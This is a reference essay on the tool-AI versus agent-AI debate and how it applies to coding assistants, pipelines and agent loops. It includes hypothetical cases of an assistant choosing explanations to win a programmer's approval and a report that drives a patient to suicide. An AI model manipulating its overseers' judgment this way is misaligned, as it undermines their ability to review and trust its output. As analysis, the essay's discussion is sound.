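# Which software tasks need an agentic AI and which a tool-like AI can do

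## What the dispute between tool AI and agent AI is about

Tool AI and agent AI are two ways of using a capable artificial intelligence. Tool-like AI returns information or a proposed change, and leaves the choice of steps and the decision to act to people or to fixed code written beforehand. In agentic AI, the model itself chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. The distinction comes from a debate in 2011 and 2012 about the safety of machines far more capable than any at the time. It has since become an everyday question in software engineering, where programmers can use the same language model (a program that produces text, including computer code, in response to text) in either way.

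The appeal of a tool is that a person decides whether to act on the machine's output. Sceptics reply that valuable work doesn't divide neatly into machine output and human action. Someone who restructures a large program, for example, often learns what the next edit has to be from what the last one broke. This objection is about particular tasks, whereas the original argument discussed few of them and was about what would make machines in general dangerous.

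### Karnofsky's proposal

The *Tool AI* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the site that hosted most of the argument, credits the term to Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, a research charity that warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. The institute expected an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way, to pursue some goal so powerfully that nobody could stop it.

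Karnofsky wondered why such a machine should do anything beyond answering. He first worked the idea out with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, in a phone call and a string of emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited into a transcript. His model was Google Maps. Simplified, the program he had in mind runs like this:

```
goal = interpret(user_request)
for each action in possible_actions:
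    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = goal(outcome)
    if score is the highest so far: best = action
report(best)
```

The last of these lines displays the winning plan with its predicted consequences, and then the program stops. None of the lines sends a command to the outside world.

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) describes the difference between a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions. Both begin with "Calculate which action A would maximize parameter P, based on existing data set D." The tool's next instruction is to "Summarize this calculation in a user-friendly manner", including the intermediate outcomes that the action would probably cause and the other actions that score well. The agent's next instruction is "Execute Action A." Programmers can write the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution, which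 Karnofsky thought was possible for nearly all software at the time.

In Karnofsky's account, Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change a setting and get another. The program has no score that rises when the driver follows its route, so nothing rewards it for tricking anyone. Karnofsky distinguished this kind of tool from an "oracle AI", which he had seen other writers describe as an agent locked in a box. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone deliberately.

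Some people had told him that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this process must end in an agent. He doubted both claims, and suggested that a tool could take part in self-improvement that stops after a set number of rounds and produces a new tool. Others expected teams to release agents in a race for power. He answered that even then the remedy would be security measures against reckless people, since they were unlikely to apply a theory of well-behaved agents.

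The objection that matters most for software is that a machine that needs more information must get it, which is already a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that his tool takes its data set as given and, if more data would help, reports what to collect and why. It might also have a short list of safe, simple actions for fetching data, and people could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. Opening files and running tests on a copy of a program would arguably fit on that list. But his argument sets no limit on how many reviews people can drop before the system stops being a tool.

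Tallinn worried instead that anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool and carries out each answer, so that the pair would behave as an agent. His example was a loop that asks the tool for the best data packets to send over the internet to strip the atmosphere of oxygen. Karnofsky conceded that such an extension was probably easy to write. But he had already said that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless somebody connects it to one, and that doing so is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

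It has proved both with code. Programmers use the word scaffold for the ordinary code around a model that feeds it inputs, runs commands and handles its outputs. A scaffold that runs whatever command the model proposes is a small version of Tallinn's master program. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works this way. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), all staff or paid contractors of OpenAI, report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026.

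### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, had briefly addressed the idea in an earlier essay, arguing that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think" because good answers are rare among possible answers and finding them takes a directed search. Karnofsky found this vague. The LessWrong discussion thread *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints in full the passage where he says so. Yudkowsky gave a longer answer, in four points, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (12 June 2012).

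Karnofsky had suggested that a tool could make the institute's work moot. Yudkowsky first replied that much the same specialists would have to build tools and agents. He thought the two differ more on the outside than on the inside, since both need a predictive model of the world and have to locate their user within it.

Yudkowsky's second point was that the short English description of a tool leaves out the hard parts. Karnofsky's loop tries every possible action, which no real route planner does. A programmer would use a method such as A* search, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to explore promising routes first. A faster, weighted version guarantees only that the route is at most *w* times as long as the shortest one, where *w* is a number the programmer sets. The result therefore depends on the search method as well as the goal. On harder problems, the search itself becomes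 very difficult. People needed about thirty years of mathematics and computing to find a procedure that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most twenty moves, and Yudkowsky inferred that a planner able to outdo humanity on such problems would have to do original research and write its own code.

The program's last line, which displays a report to the user, looks harmless but can also cause harm. The chess computer Deep Blue can recommend a pawn move, but its reason is a tree of billions of positions. A planner might propose a DNA sequence that cures cancer, and no human could check the claim by reading the sequence. If the designers then require plans that people understand, the program has to model its user, predict how each possible explanation would change the user's beliefs, and choose an explanation on that basis. In an example Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient wants to be rid of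 a disease as cheaply as possible. The program does nothing but display a report that death is certain, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost.

Third, he denied that software naturally works by giving advice. A computer reallocates its memory without a pop-up window, a car applies stability control unasked, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software that consults them and overlook the rest. He argued that consulting a human is usually more trouble than it is worth, and the essayist Gwern Branwen later developed this into a general case for agents. His last point, which followed from the others, was that judging which designs are safe takes trained specialists, even if they end up favouring tools.

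In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more exact using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. A program would compute an approximation of AIXI's best policy, print it, and answer questions about its effects by a fixed procedure. People would examine the output, adjust the goal, and repeat the process until the policy looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI's goals range only over its own stream of inputs, so nobody could express a goal about the outside world in its terms. He added that its predictions come from a huge mixture of programs whose inner workings no person could interpret. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps also has limited inputs and unreadable internals, yet its developers built a display that makes its predictions intelligible. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a film-recommendation contest, which blended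 107 algorithms and would make the reasons for its predictions far harder to recover, and the two did not settle the question.

In 2012, Karnofsky's side had no example of a general-purpose system that would draft a plan or a piece of code and then stop. Language models now provide one. Yudkowsky's warning about the last line has also held up, since a reviewer who can see all of a proposed change of several thousand lines may still have to take much of it on trust.

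### Three meanings of "agentic"

The two men were partly arguing about different properties, and the word "agentic" now covers at least three. Choice of steps means the model decides what to do next. Authority to act means the system's outputs take effect without a person's approval. Pursuit of goals means the system predicts the consequences of each candidate output and selects the output whose consequences score best.

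Current usage blurs the distinction between tool AI and agent AI. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent and defines one as an AI system with software tools that let it take actions, such as running code. Johnston and colleagues treat Codex as agentic and ChatGPT as conversational, but add that the line is not absolute. In one week of June 2026, 60.3 per cent of exchanges with Codex and 21.9 per cent of those with ChatGPT involved at least one external software tool.

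A coding assistant can have any of the three properties alone. Suppose a programmer wants to know where a program calculates sales tax. The assistant opens one file, finds a reference to another, opens that, and reports the line. It chooses every step, but it has permission only to read, and it does not compare how different answers would affect the programmer.

A company might also have a script that sends new interface text to a model every night for translation and publishes whatever comes back. The model only answers a single request, so it has no steps to choose, and nothing in the arrangement weighs consequences. But the model still has authority to act, because its translations reach customers without anyone's approval.

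A system can pursue a goal even when people fix its steps and make the final decision. For example, a programming assistant might draft fifty explanations of a proposed change, estimate how likely the programmer is to accept the change after reading each one, and display the explanation with the highest estimate. The programmer still decides, but the system has chosen its words for their effect on the reader, which is the danger Yudkowsky saw in the reporting step. Requiring approval doesn't remove this danger, because the system selects the explanation most likely to win approval.

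Karnofsky's two instruction sets differ in whether the AI has authority to act, and he believed that an AI without that authority would not pursue goals either. Yudkowsky's best argument is that it still could. His everyday counterexamples prove less than they seem to. A car's stability control acts without approval, which suggests that waiting for approval is often too slow, but it follows rules that engineers wrote, so it doesn't show that a machine has to choose its own steps. Choice of steps hardly came up in 2012, except in the exchange about data collection. People usually have this property in mind when they say that restructuring a large codebase needs an agent. If they are right, a person could still approve the finished work before it took effect.

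### Four ways to arrange a coding assistant

An online shop's software might have a fault that makes it refund the tax on the whole order when a customer returns one item. The shop's repository contains the software's thousands of files and their history. The files include a test suite, a collection of small programs that run parts of the software and compare the results with the expected ones. The repair would be a patch, a proposed set of edits to the repository.

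When using a single model call, the programmer finds the refund code, pastes it into a chat window with a description of the fault, and receives a corrected version. The model has only the code the programmer supplied and gets no feedback on whether the correction works. The programmer applies the patch, runs the tests, and decides what to try next if one fails.

In a fixed pipeline, the scaffold carries out a sequence of steps that people wrote in advance. For example, a search program lists files that share words with the bug report. One model call picks the five most likely to contain the bug, another writes a patch, and the scaffold applies the patch to a copy of the repository and runs the test suite. If a test fails, the scaffold sends the error message back to the model for another attempt, perhaps up to three times. The result of a step can change what happens next, but only in ways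 the designers planned for. If fixing the bug requires information from the payment provider's documentation, and nobody wrote a step for consulting it, the pipeline can't look it up.

An agent loop leaves that decision to the model. Willison (2025), a developer who writes about language models, described an agent that writes some code, runs and tests it with a software tool, inspects the result, and edits and tries again if there are errors. It may also search the repository or look up documentation on the web. It continues until it reaches a loosely defined "done" state or gets stuck, and then a skilled person reviews the work. The loop usually belongs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where people can undo the agent's actions and nothing should reach real systems.

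In June 2025 Willison added that the reviewer almost always found the problem unsolved and had to prompt again. His description of the loop is still useful, but his assessment of the results is out of date. According to Anthropic's own figures, the success rate of its coding agent, Claude Code, doubled on its staff's most challenging tasks between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

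The same loop can run on a live system, where actions affect real users or data. The model now reads the shop's error logs, changes the refund code, releases the new version to customers and checks whether the errors stop. Anthropic found a cluster of such work in its traffic, deploying bug fixes to production web applications, although it could not rule out that some of the actions were simulated. Even here, the model chooses the steps, but a separate setting determines whether it needs approval to take them. Claude Code by default requires the user to approve each action. Newer users switch to full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 per cent.

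### Why software became the test case

Code is easier to check than most other products of office work because a computer can run it. A legal memo with a mistake looks much like one without, whereas a faulty patch may fail to compile or break a test within minutes, and the error message often points to the line. Johnston and colleagues give this as one reason why OpenAI first designed Codex for software development, calling its outputs "comparatively easy to verify". Refactoring changes the internal structure of software while keeping its behaviour the same, so people can check it by running the old and new versions on the same inputs. These checks can miss mistakes that the tests and inputs don't cover. If no test covers returning a single item from a larger order, the shop's faulty refund code will pass every time.

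Software is also the field where people use agents most. Anthropic classified 998,481 actions that models took through its public API in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly 50 per cent were in software engineering. No other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The figure covers only one provider and relies on that provider's own model to classify the actions. It also counts individual actions, so an agent that edits forty files to fix one bug counts forty times as much as an agent that sends a single email.

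## How to define a task that a tool-like system could not do

People may use coding agents heavily because an agent is less trouble to set up than a pipeline, so heavy use doesn't show that software tasks need them. A task needs an agent only if every simpler arrangement falls short, and nobody can check that without knowing how much failure, expense and damage is acceptable. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) comes closest to a usable test. It proposes that a team commit, before building an agent, to a measurable gain that would justify one. Its example is a hospital system that must cut delays in discharging patients by at least 20 per cent over 90 cases. The definition below is this reference's own, and it combines that advance commitment with a comparison to pipelines that use the same model.

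### The definition

Four settings come first: a model M, a budget B of computing and human time, a required success rate p, and a tolerated rate of harm e. Relative to these, a class of tasks T needs an agent under the following condition:

```
some agent loop using M within B
    succeeds on at least a share p of T
    and causes harm on at most a share e of T,
and no fixed pipeline using M within B does both
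```

A single call counts as a pipeline with one step. Whether a system is an agent depends only on whether it chooses its own steps, so a loop that works in a sandbox and needs a person to approve its patch still counts as an agent.

T has to be a class of tasks, because once the right patch for a single request is known, a script that prints it is a working pipeline. For example, T might be all requests to add a parameter to a function in one company's repositories. The programmers would have to finish the pipeline before seeing the requests used to test it. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), which describes a way to train models for software work, represents a single task as a triple (R, q, E). R is the repository, q describes the problem in ordinary language, and E is an "evaluation oracle", usually a test suite, that checks whether the result is right. T is then a collection of such triples.

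In *daVinci-Dev*, the agent also revises its work using feedback from E. A fair comparison would use separate tests for feedback and for the final evaluation. The pipeline should be able to run any test the agent can run, and both should be judged on tests that neither has had access to, because repeated attempts can produce a patch that passes a known test without fixing the fault.

The budget matters because a pipeline with unlimited computing could generate a million patches and test them all, and a programmer with unlimited time could steer an ordinary chat window through almost any task, reading each answer and choosing the next request. Using the chat window this way is still tool-like, since the programmer picks the steps, but it may take all day. A claim that a task needs an agent is therefore partly a claim about people's time, including the time they spend writing the pipeline,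 divided among the tasks it handles. It also matters whose time it is. *Not All Problems Are Nails, Not All Tools Should Be Hammers* (Rytilahti, Puhtila and colleagues, 2026) judges AI help with refactoring to be more useful to people with technical knowledge than to those without, partly because the changes can break code and somebody has to notice.

Harm needs its own definition. For the online shop, it might mean that a customer pays the wrong amount. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, argue that acceptable thresholds depend on the use and would differ greatly between, for example, education and healthcare. Changing either threshold can change whether the task needs an agent. If the best possible pipeline completes 80 per cent of the changes and the best agent 93 per cent, and neither causes harm, the work needs an agent at p = 0.9 but not at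 p = 0.75.

A task needs an agent *minimally* if removing any one of its difficult features would let some pipeline succeed. A team might say that its project needs an agent because the code is large, old, badly documented and slow to test. If pipelines still fail on a tenth of the code, size isn't part of the reason, so the team can drop it. The team can test the other features the same way until every remaining one matters. If a task needs an agent for two independent reasons, removing either one changes nothing, so the task isn't minimal. It is clearer to treat it as two tasks.

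### Proving and refuting need

A single agent loop that performs well enough shows that agents can do the task. The claim that no pipeline can do it is harder to establish, because it covers every pipeline that anyone could write within the budget. One working pipeline would refute it. Even if ten pipelines fail, another might succeed, for example because it gives the model the full error message instead of only saying that a test failed.

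Failed pipelines are still evidence that a tool-like system can't do the task, especially when capable people built them with the same model, budget and access to tests as the agent, and wanted them to work. Researchers can sometimes rule out a whole family of pipelines by proving mathematically that any schedule fixed in advance needs more test runs than the budget allows.

Even showing that one pipeline works takes some testing. If it completes 29 out of 29 tasks drawn at random from the class, we can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is at least 90 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it does harm less than once in 1,000 tasks takes about 3,000 runs without harm. A trial of a few hundred tasks can therefore be large enough to show whether a system meets the required success rate p, but too small to show whether it stays below a low limit e on the rate of harm.

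Arora and colleagues' test has a similar asymmetry. A task that meets most of its six criteria is a strong candidate for an agent, but a fixed workflow that already performs adequately rules an agent out. The criteria are that the steps are too open-ended to lay out in advance, the material is unstructured, the task requires action across several systems, people can check progress, people can limit harm, and the agent has a measurable advantage. They write that the decision to use an agent "cannot be falsified" without a threshold set in advance. They consulted two senior practitioners on the test but have not yet validated it on real projects.

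Their worked example from software is an assistant that checks proposed changes against style rules and drafts comments. They recommend a simple pipeline around a prompted model rather than an agent, because the rules are explicit and the steps largely known. That seems right for such a narrow job. But "code review" can also mean finding out whether a change breaks something elsewhere, and a reviewer may have to trace the change's effects through the repository to do that.

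Whether a task needs an agent also depends on the model, so a finding that only agents could do a task in 2024 applies only to the models of 2024. A weak model may fail both as an agent and in every pipeline. A better model may succeed in a loop, where it can recover from its mistakes, but still fail in every pipeline. A later model may write the right patch in a single call often enough to meet p, and the task then no longer needs an agent.

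People sometimes say that a tool-like AI could not *safely* do a task. They might mean that it would cause too much harm. For example, a pipeline might overlook part of the shop's code, so that customers pay the wrong price, while an agent that investigates further finds the problem. This fits the definition, because the pipelines fail on e. But they might mean that only an agent can do the task at all, and that nobody has established whether the agent is safe. In that case no agent loop has yet met both thresholds, so nobody has shown that the task needs an agent in the sense defined here. The sensible response may be to leave the work to people, even though the statement sounds like an argument for using an agent.

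### One change, five versions

The shop's software has a function, `format_price(amount)`, that turns a number into text such as "€12.50". The shop wants to sell in other currencies, so the function must take a second parameter, the currency. The function has about 200 callers, which are the places in the code that call it.

In the easiest version, every existing caller should pass euros. The shop's compiler, the program that translates its source code into a form the computer can run, reports every call with a missing value. An ordinary refactoring program can insert the same value everywhere, so the job requires no model. An agent could do worse. If it edited the 200 callers one at a time, with a 1 in 100 chance of overlooking each, it would update them all only about 13 per cent of the time, although compiling the result would expose the omissions. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues,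 2026) makes the general point that a model in charge of a loop may repeat or skip items, whereas ordinary code runs the loop exactly as many times as it should.

Suppose instead that each caller needs a value that has to be inferred from the surrounding code. An invoice might take the currency from the customer's account, and a sales report from its own header. The compiler can still list the callers, and a script can send each one to the model with the code around it and ask for the missing value. A fixed pipeline is plausibly enough, and a single call might be too if all the relevant code fits into one request. But code with the wrong currency still compiles, so keeping harm below e will take tests or a reviewer.

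Some callers may appear only when the tests run. For example, Python code can assemble a function's name from pieces of text, so a search for `format_price` misses the call. When a test reaches that call, the program stops with an error that gives the file and line. A pipeline can run the tests, extract these locations, have the model write each repair and repeat for up to ten rounds. This procedure adapts to the test results, but people wrote its branches in advance, so a fixed pipeline with execution feedback is plausibly enough. Both the pipeline and an agent could still miss callers that no test reaches.

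The case for an agent is much stronger when each choice determines which files must change next. Suppose a caller deep in the delivery code has no currency to pass. A programmer could change the functions above it to pass one down, and then edit their callers too. Storing a currency with every price would avoid that, but would change the code that creates and saves prices. Reading a shop-wide setting would be a tiny edit, but it would fail as soon as two customers paid in different currencies. Each solution requires edits to different files, and a problem found there may be a reason to go back and choose again. The weakest system that could plausibly do this task is an agent loop in a sandbox.

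Even here, a pipeline could pass the currency in from the calling code every time and use the compiler's errors to find the next edits. It could also begin with one model call that chooses among the three solutions. If success means only that the code compiles and the tests pass, these pipelines might do well, and anyone who claims that the task needs an agent should try them. The example may also be minimal, because the script that asks for one value at a time would work if every caller had a currency nearby, and the pipeline that follows the compiler's errors would work if one solution were right everywhere.

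In the last version, some callers exist only in live services. For example, a warehouse company's software requests formatted prices over the internet, and the shop can't see that software or discover it from the sandbox. But the shop can keep the old form of the function working beside the new one, log every use, contact the companies in the log, and remove the old form after 90 days without a call. People can write all these steps in advance, so a fixed pipeline is plausibly enough, with a person approving the removal. If the old form must be removed by a certain date and the logs don't identify who is calling, somebody has to investigate, and an agent with read-only access might help. Live callers make it more dangerous to give a system authority to act, without necessarily making the steps harder to plan.

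### Where published definitions draw the line

*Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) surveys 242 studies. Like this reference, it separates pipelines from agents by whether people or the model decides the order of work. It divides resolving a reported issue into five functions: preparing the repository, finding the relevant code, repairing it, validating patches and selecting one. Either kind of system can perform all five, so a system that runs tests isn't necessarily an agent.

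Jiang, Lo and Liu nevertheless call both agent loops and fixed pipelines "agentic". They write that real issues demand agentic capabilities, but they are contrasting these with single-step approaches, so a pipeline could meet that demand. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, also uses "agentic systems" for both, but calls only agent loops "agents" and calls fixed pipelines "workflows". It advises developers to use the simplest arrangement that works, and to turn to agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps.

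One of these workflows, in which a central model divides a request into subtasks and passes them to other model calls, is a borderline case. Anthropic recommends it for complex code changes because the files to edit depend on the request. It is a fixed pipeline of variable length if the central model lists the subtasks once and code works through them, but an agent loop if the model receives the results and keeps adding subtasks. "Routing" is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic calls it a workflow when a model sorts requests and code sends each down a prepared path, whereas *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives "dynamic routing" as a reason to move to an agent. These uses are compatible only if "dynamic" means that nobody prepared the paths.

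In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) use five levels, each with a code example, instead of a single line between tool-like and agentic systems. The table's last column shows where each level falls among the arrangements used in this report.

| Level | What the model controls | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's flow | Single call |
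| Router | Which prepared path runs | Fixed pipeline |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | Fixed pipeline, if code decides what follows |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether to continue | Agent loop |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the system then runs | Either |

The top level doesn't fit a scale based on choice of steps. Its example code writes a program from the user's request and runs it, but a fixed pipeline that writes a patch and runs the test suite does much the same. Mitchell and colleagues worry about systems that write and run code beyond limits set in advance, which is mostly a matter of authority.

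Some definitions of "agentic" include properties that would make it harder to test whether a task needs an agentic system. François and colleagues avoid a yes-or-no definition and suggest that, among other factors, systems tend to be more agentic when their environment is more complex. On that reading, complex tasks need agentic systems partly by definition. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) adopts a definition in which an agent's actions change the state of other systems, which excludes an assistant that explores a repository but can only read it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) includes persistence over extended periods in its definition, which excludes an agent that fixes one bug and shuts down.

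*Work Agents* (2026) classifies tasks by the broadest form of work they require, from conversation to single actions to whole workflows. This measures how much responsibility people delegate, but they can delegate a good deal of it to an ordinary script, such as one that runs every stage of a website's nightly release.

### Rewriting an agent as fixed code

A critic could say that the definition is empty because an agent loop is itself a short program that people wrote:

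```
history = [request]
repeat:
    action = model(history)
    if action is "stop": end
    result = run(action)
    add action and result to history
```

Anthropic describes agents as typically "just LLMs [large language models] using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". If such a loop counts as a fixed pipeline, then a fixed pipeline can do every task that an agent can, and no task needs an agent.

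But the program fixes only the cycle. A programmer cannot tell from reading it whether a failed test will lead to another edit, a search or a look at the documentation. With a pipeline, the programmer can list the actions that may follow each result and find the rule that selects among them. In *daVinci-Dev*'s notation, an agent draws its next action *a* from π_θ(*a* | *h*, *q*), the probability of each action given the request *q* and the history *h* of earlier actions and results, where θ is the model's trained weights. A pipeline's next action also depends on *q* and *h*, but people wrote the rule that selects it.

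The same comparison exposes a gap in *daVinci-Dev*'s argument that software tasks make interaction "necessary". *daVinci-Dev* argues that the agent doesn't know at first which of perhaps thousands of files matter, and must refine its solution from feedback. The system therefore has to search and test, but a pipeline can do both, so the argument doesn't show that the model has to decide when to do them.

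Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, places both designs on one continuum by treating them as schedulers, systems that decide which waiting job runs next. In an agent loop, which Wei found in 42 of 70 open-source agent projects, the model makes that decision and nobody can inspect the rule behind it. Wei proposes fixing an explicit graph of steps before work starts, so that any change to the structure requires a new version of the plan, but reports no experiments testing this design.

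Qi and colleagues have built systems that fall between the extremes. The program might use the model to choose the next prepared stage, then branch on the answer. For an open-ended job such as looking for security faults, the program runs a loop with a maximum number of steps, and the model decides what to do at each step. They say the program governs all control flow, but also that the workflow is "not a fixed pipeline". By the definition here, the search for security faults is an agent loop with a step limit. They accept that fully exploratory tasks may benefit from letting the model control the workflow.

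With this design, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 86.8 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld, which involve operating a computer through its screen, compared with 72.1 per cent on the public leaderboard. Qi and colleagues took the lower figure from the leaderboard instead of running a matched comparison, so the gap may have causes other than the design. It is still large enough that we should not judge all agents, or all pipelines, by one example.

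A programmer could in principle turn an agent into a fixed pipeline by writing a branch for every possible sequence of actions and having the model choose only among those branches. If the agent takes twelve steps with ten possible actions at each, that requires a trillion branches, far too many for people to write. The programmer could shorten the code by putting the choice back inside a loop, but that would make it an agent loop again. With two steps and three possible actions at each, there are only nine branches, which are easy to write. The boundary is therefore a matter of degree. For borderline designs, reporting how many choices the model makes, and from how many options, is more informative than arguing over the name.

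## Why choosing each step from the last result can matter

A programmer who knows the result of one test can often skip most of the others. This is the strongest general reason to choose steps along the way instead of in advance, and it applies equally to a person, a script and a model.

### One bad commit among 1,024

A commit is a recorded change to a repository. Suppose an old version of the online shop's software refunded tax correctly, but today's version, 1,024 commits later, refunds too much. One of those commits introduced the fault, which has been there ever since. A programmer can rebuild the software as it stood after any commit and process a trial refund. If the refund is correct, a later commit introduced the fault. If it is wrong, that commit or an earlier one did.

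The best version to test first is the one after commit 512, because either result rules out half of the candidates. Testing the middle of the remaining commits each time leaves 256, then 128, and so on. After ten tests a single commit is left, since 2^10 = 1,024. Programmers call this bisection.

Ten tests are far too few if the programmer has to choose them all before seeing any result. Suppose she doesn't test the version after commit 700. Then she can't tell whether commit 700 or commit 701 introduced the bug, because every other version behaves the same in either case. The same is true of every other version between the working one and the broken one, so she has to test all 1,023.

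There are useful compromises. With 31 tests at once she can cut the history into 32 blocks of 32 commits, then run 31 more inside the guilty block. If each test takes six minutes and she has enough machines, the options look like this:

| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 60 minutes |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 12 minutes |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 6 minutes |

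Waiting for each result therefore saves computing but takes longer. A team limited to 100 tests can rule out every schedule fixed in advance, but a team with idle machines and an urgent fault might prefer a fixed schedule.

Someone who chooses every test beforehand needs at most 2^d − 1 tests to replace any procedure that uses up to *d* yes-or-no tests in sequence. The procedure forms a tree, with one first test, two possible second tests depending on the answer, four possible third tests, and so on, for a total of at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(d−1) = 2^d − 1 tests. Someone could run all of them first, then start at the top and follow the recorded answers down to the same conclusion. For *d* = 10 the limit is 1,023, so no ten-test procedure is harder to replace with tests chosen beforehand than bisection.

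The rule assumes that the tests don't affect one another. If one trial refund empties the shop's table of orders, the next test runs on a changed system. Running each test on a fresh copy of the software solves this in a sandbox, but not on a live system, where some actions can't be undone.

Software tests also return more than yes or no. If each of five successive tests could end in any of 100 different error messages, each calling for a different next test, the tree would hold about 101 million tests.

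The gap can also disappear, depending on which tests are possible. Suppose the programmer numbered the commits from 0 to 1,023 in binary, with ten digits each, and could build the software with any subset of them. Her first test could include every commit whose first digit is 1, her second every commit whose second digit is 1, and so on. Ten tests fixed in advance would then identify the faulty commit, because each would reveal one digit of its number. In practice, commits build on one another, and most such subsets would not compile.

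### Bisection as fixed code

None of this requires a model. The whole search fits in a few lines, where version 0 is the old working one and version 1,024 is today's:

```
low, high = 0, 1024
while high - low > 1:
    middle = (low + high) // 2
    if refund_is_wrong(middle): high = middle
    else: low = middle
report(high)
```

Git, the program that most software projects use to keep their history, has a built-in command, `git bisect`, for finding the commit that introduced a bug. It chooses each commit to test based on the last result, but it is a fixed pipeline that doesn't use a model.

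A task whose steps depend on earlier results requires an agent only if nobody could have written down in advance both the useful next actions and a workable rule for choosing among them. Suppose the bisection ends at a commit that upgraded the shop's payment library and touched forty files. The next useful step might be to read the library's release notes, to write a small program that refunds one item through the new library and one through the old, or to look for a setting whose default changed. Which of these makes sense depends on what the commit changed, and that could be anything.

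The search can also run into unexpected problems. If version 512 doesn't compile, the script can skip it and try version 513. But if 300 versions don't compile because an outside package is no longer online, someone has to find a substitute or reconstruct the package, and a bisection script is unlikely to include that step.

If the pipeline had the model write diagnostic programs repeatedly until the cause was clear, it would become an agent loop again, because a diagnostic program can do nearly anything, including search, edit and download.

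### Gwern's argument that agents also learn better

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as having an economic advantage because human approval is slow. A method that learns which actions to take can also learn which data to study, how long to think about a hard input, which network design to use and what new data to collect, while a system given a fixed dataset is limited to what it contains.

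Much of Gwern's evidence resembles the bisection example, in that using earlier results to decide what to do next reduces the work needed. In statistics, a trial that checks its results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. In machine learning, he cites a toy problem in which letting the learner pick which examples to have labelled reduces the number needed to reach an error rate ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). With ε at one in 1,024, that means roughly ten examples instead of roughly a thousand.

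Gwern also argues that a system can get some data only by acting. Random movements of a robot arm would hardly ever grip an object, so a record of them would contain almost no successes to learn from. A system that tries its best guess and uses the result to choose a better one can gradually learn to grip the object. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, began by learning to predict moves from recorded human games. According to Gwern, playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman strength, partly by exposing it to positions that never occurred in those records.

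He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it a tool. It therefore does as well as a tool where actions don't help, and better where they do.

The best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool-like AI, because an agent can also act like a tool. But the agents people actually use were trained on limited budgets and may fall short of that. Gwern says an agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough future to benefit from what it learns by exploring. Practical comparisons between agents and tools depend on these conditions. For example, a coding agent may open forty files before answering a simple question that it could have answered immediately.

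The proof also does not establish how large the agent's advantage is. Gwern's tool takes no actions, so it poorly represents a pipeline that runs the tests and branches on the results. An agent may have no advantage over such a pipeline.

Many of Gwern's examples would help tool-like AI. He counts automatic tuning of a network's settings as a kind of action, and also attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. But a chat model that answers one request and stops uses attention throughout, and engineers can tune its settings automatically before anyone uses it. Both methods are adaptive, but neither lets the finished model choose steps in a repository or gives it authority to act there. Gwern's case is strongest for learning from the results of actions, as with AlphaGo, but even that training could produce a system that people use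 only for advice.

### Barak's reply

The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes that intelligence has to come from a system with plans of its own. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he suggests that language models are like forklifts, which have no plans but let a person lift more than a champion weightlifter. Developers train the models mostly to predict how a text continues, using existing data. A person or an agent can then use the same model, much as many drivers can use one forklift.

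Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he doesn't claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. He supposes that intelligence grows with the computing spent on a model, and that training requires trillions of small adjustments (he uses the figure of 3.6 trillion). Nobody could make that many if the model had to act and wait for a reward each time, whereas text is available at once. He therefore describes a share-trading agent built on GPT-4 as a forklift, which took 99.9 per cent of the computing, plus a thin layer of further training and instructions that makes it an agent.

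One commenter replied that this may matter less than Barak thinks. People can easily turn a good predictor into an agent, and competition gives them a reason to. Training on varied, difficult tasks also tends to produce understanding and goal-directed behaviour together. Barak's 99.9 per cent is also a rough share of computing, and the small remainder could still supply an ability that the rest lacks, such as noticing that an approach has failed.

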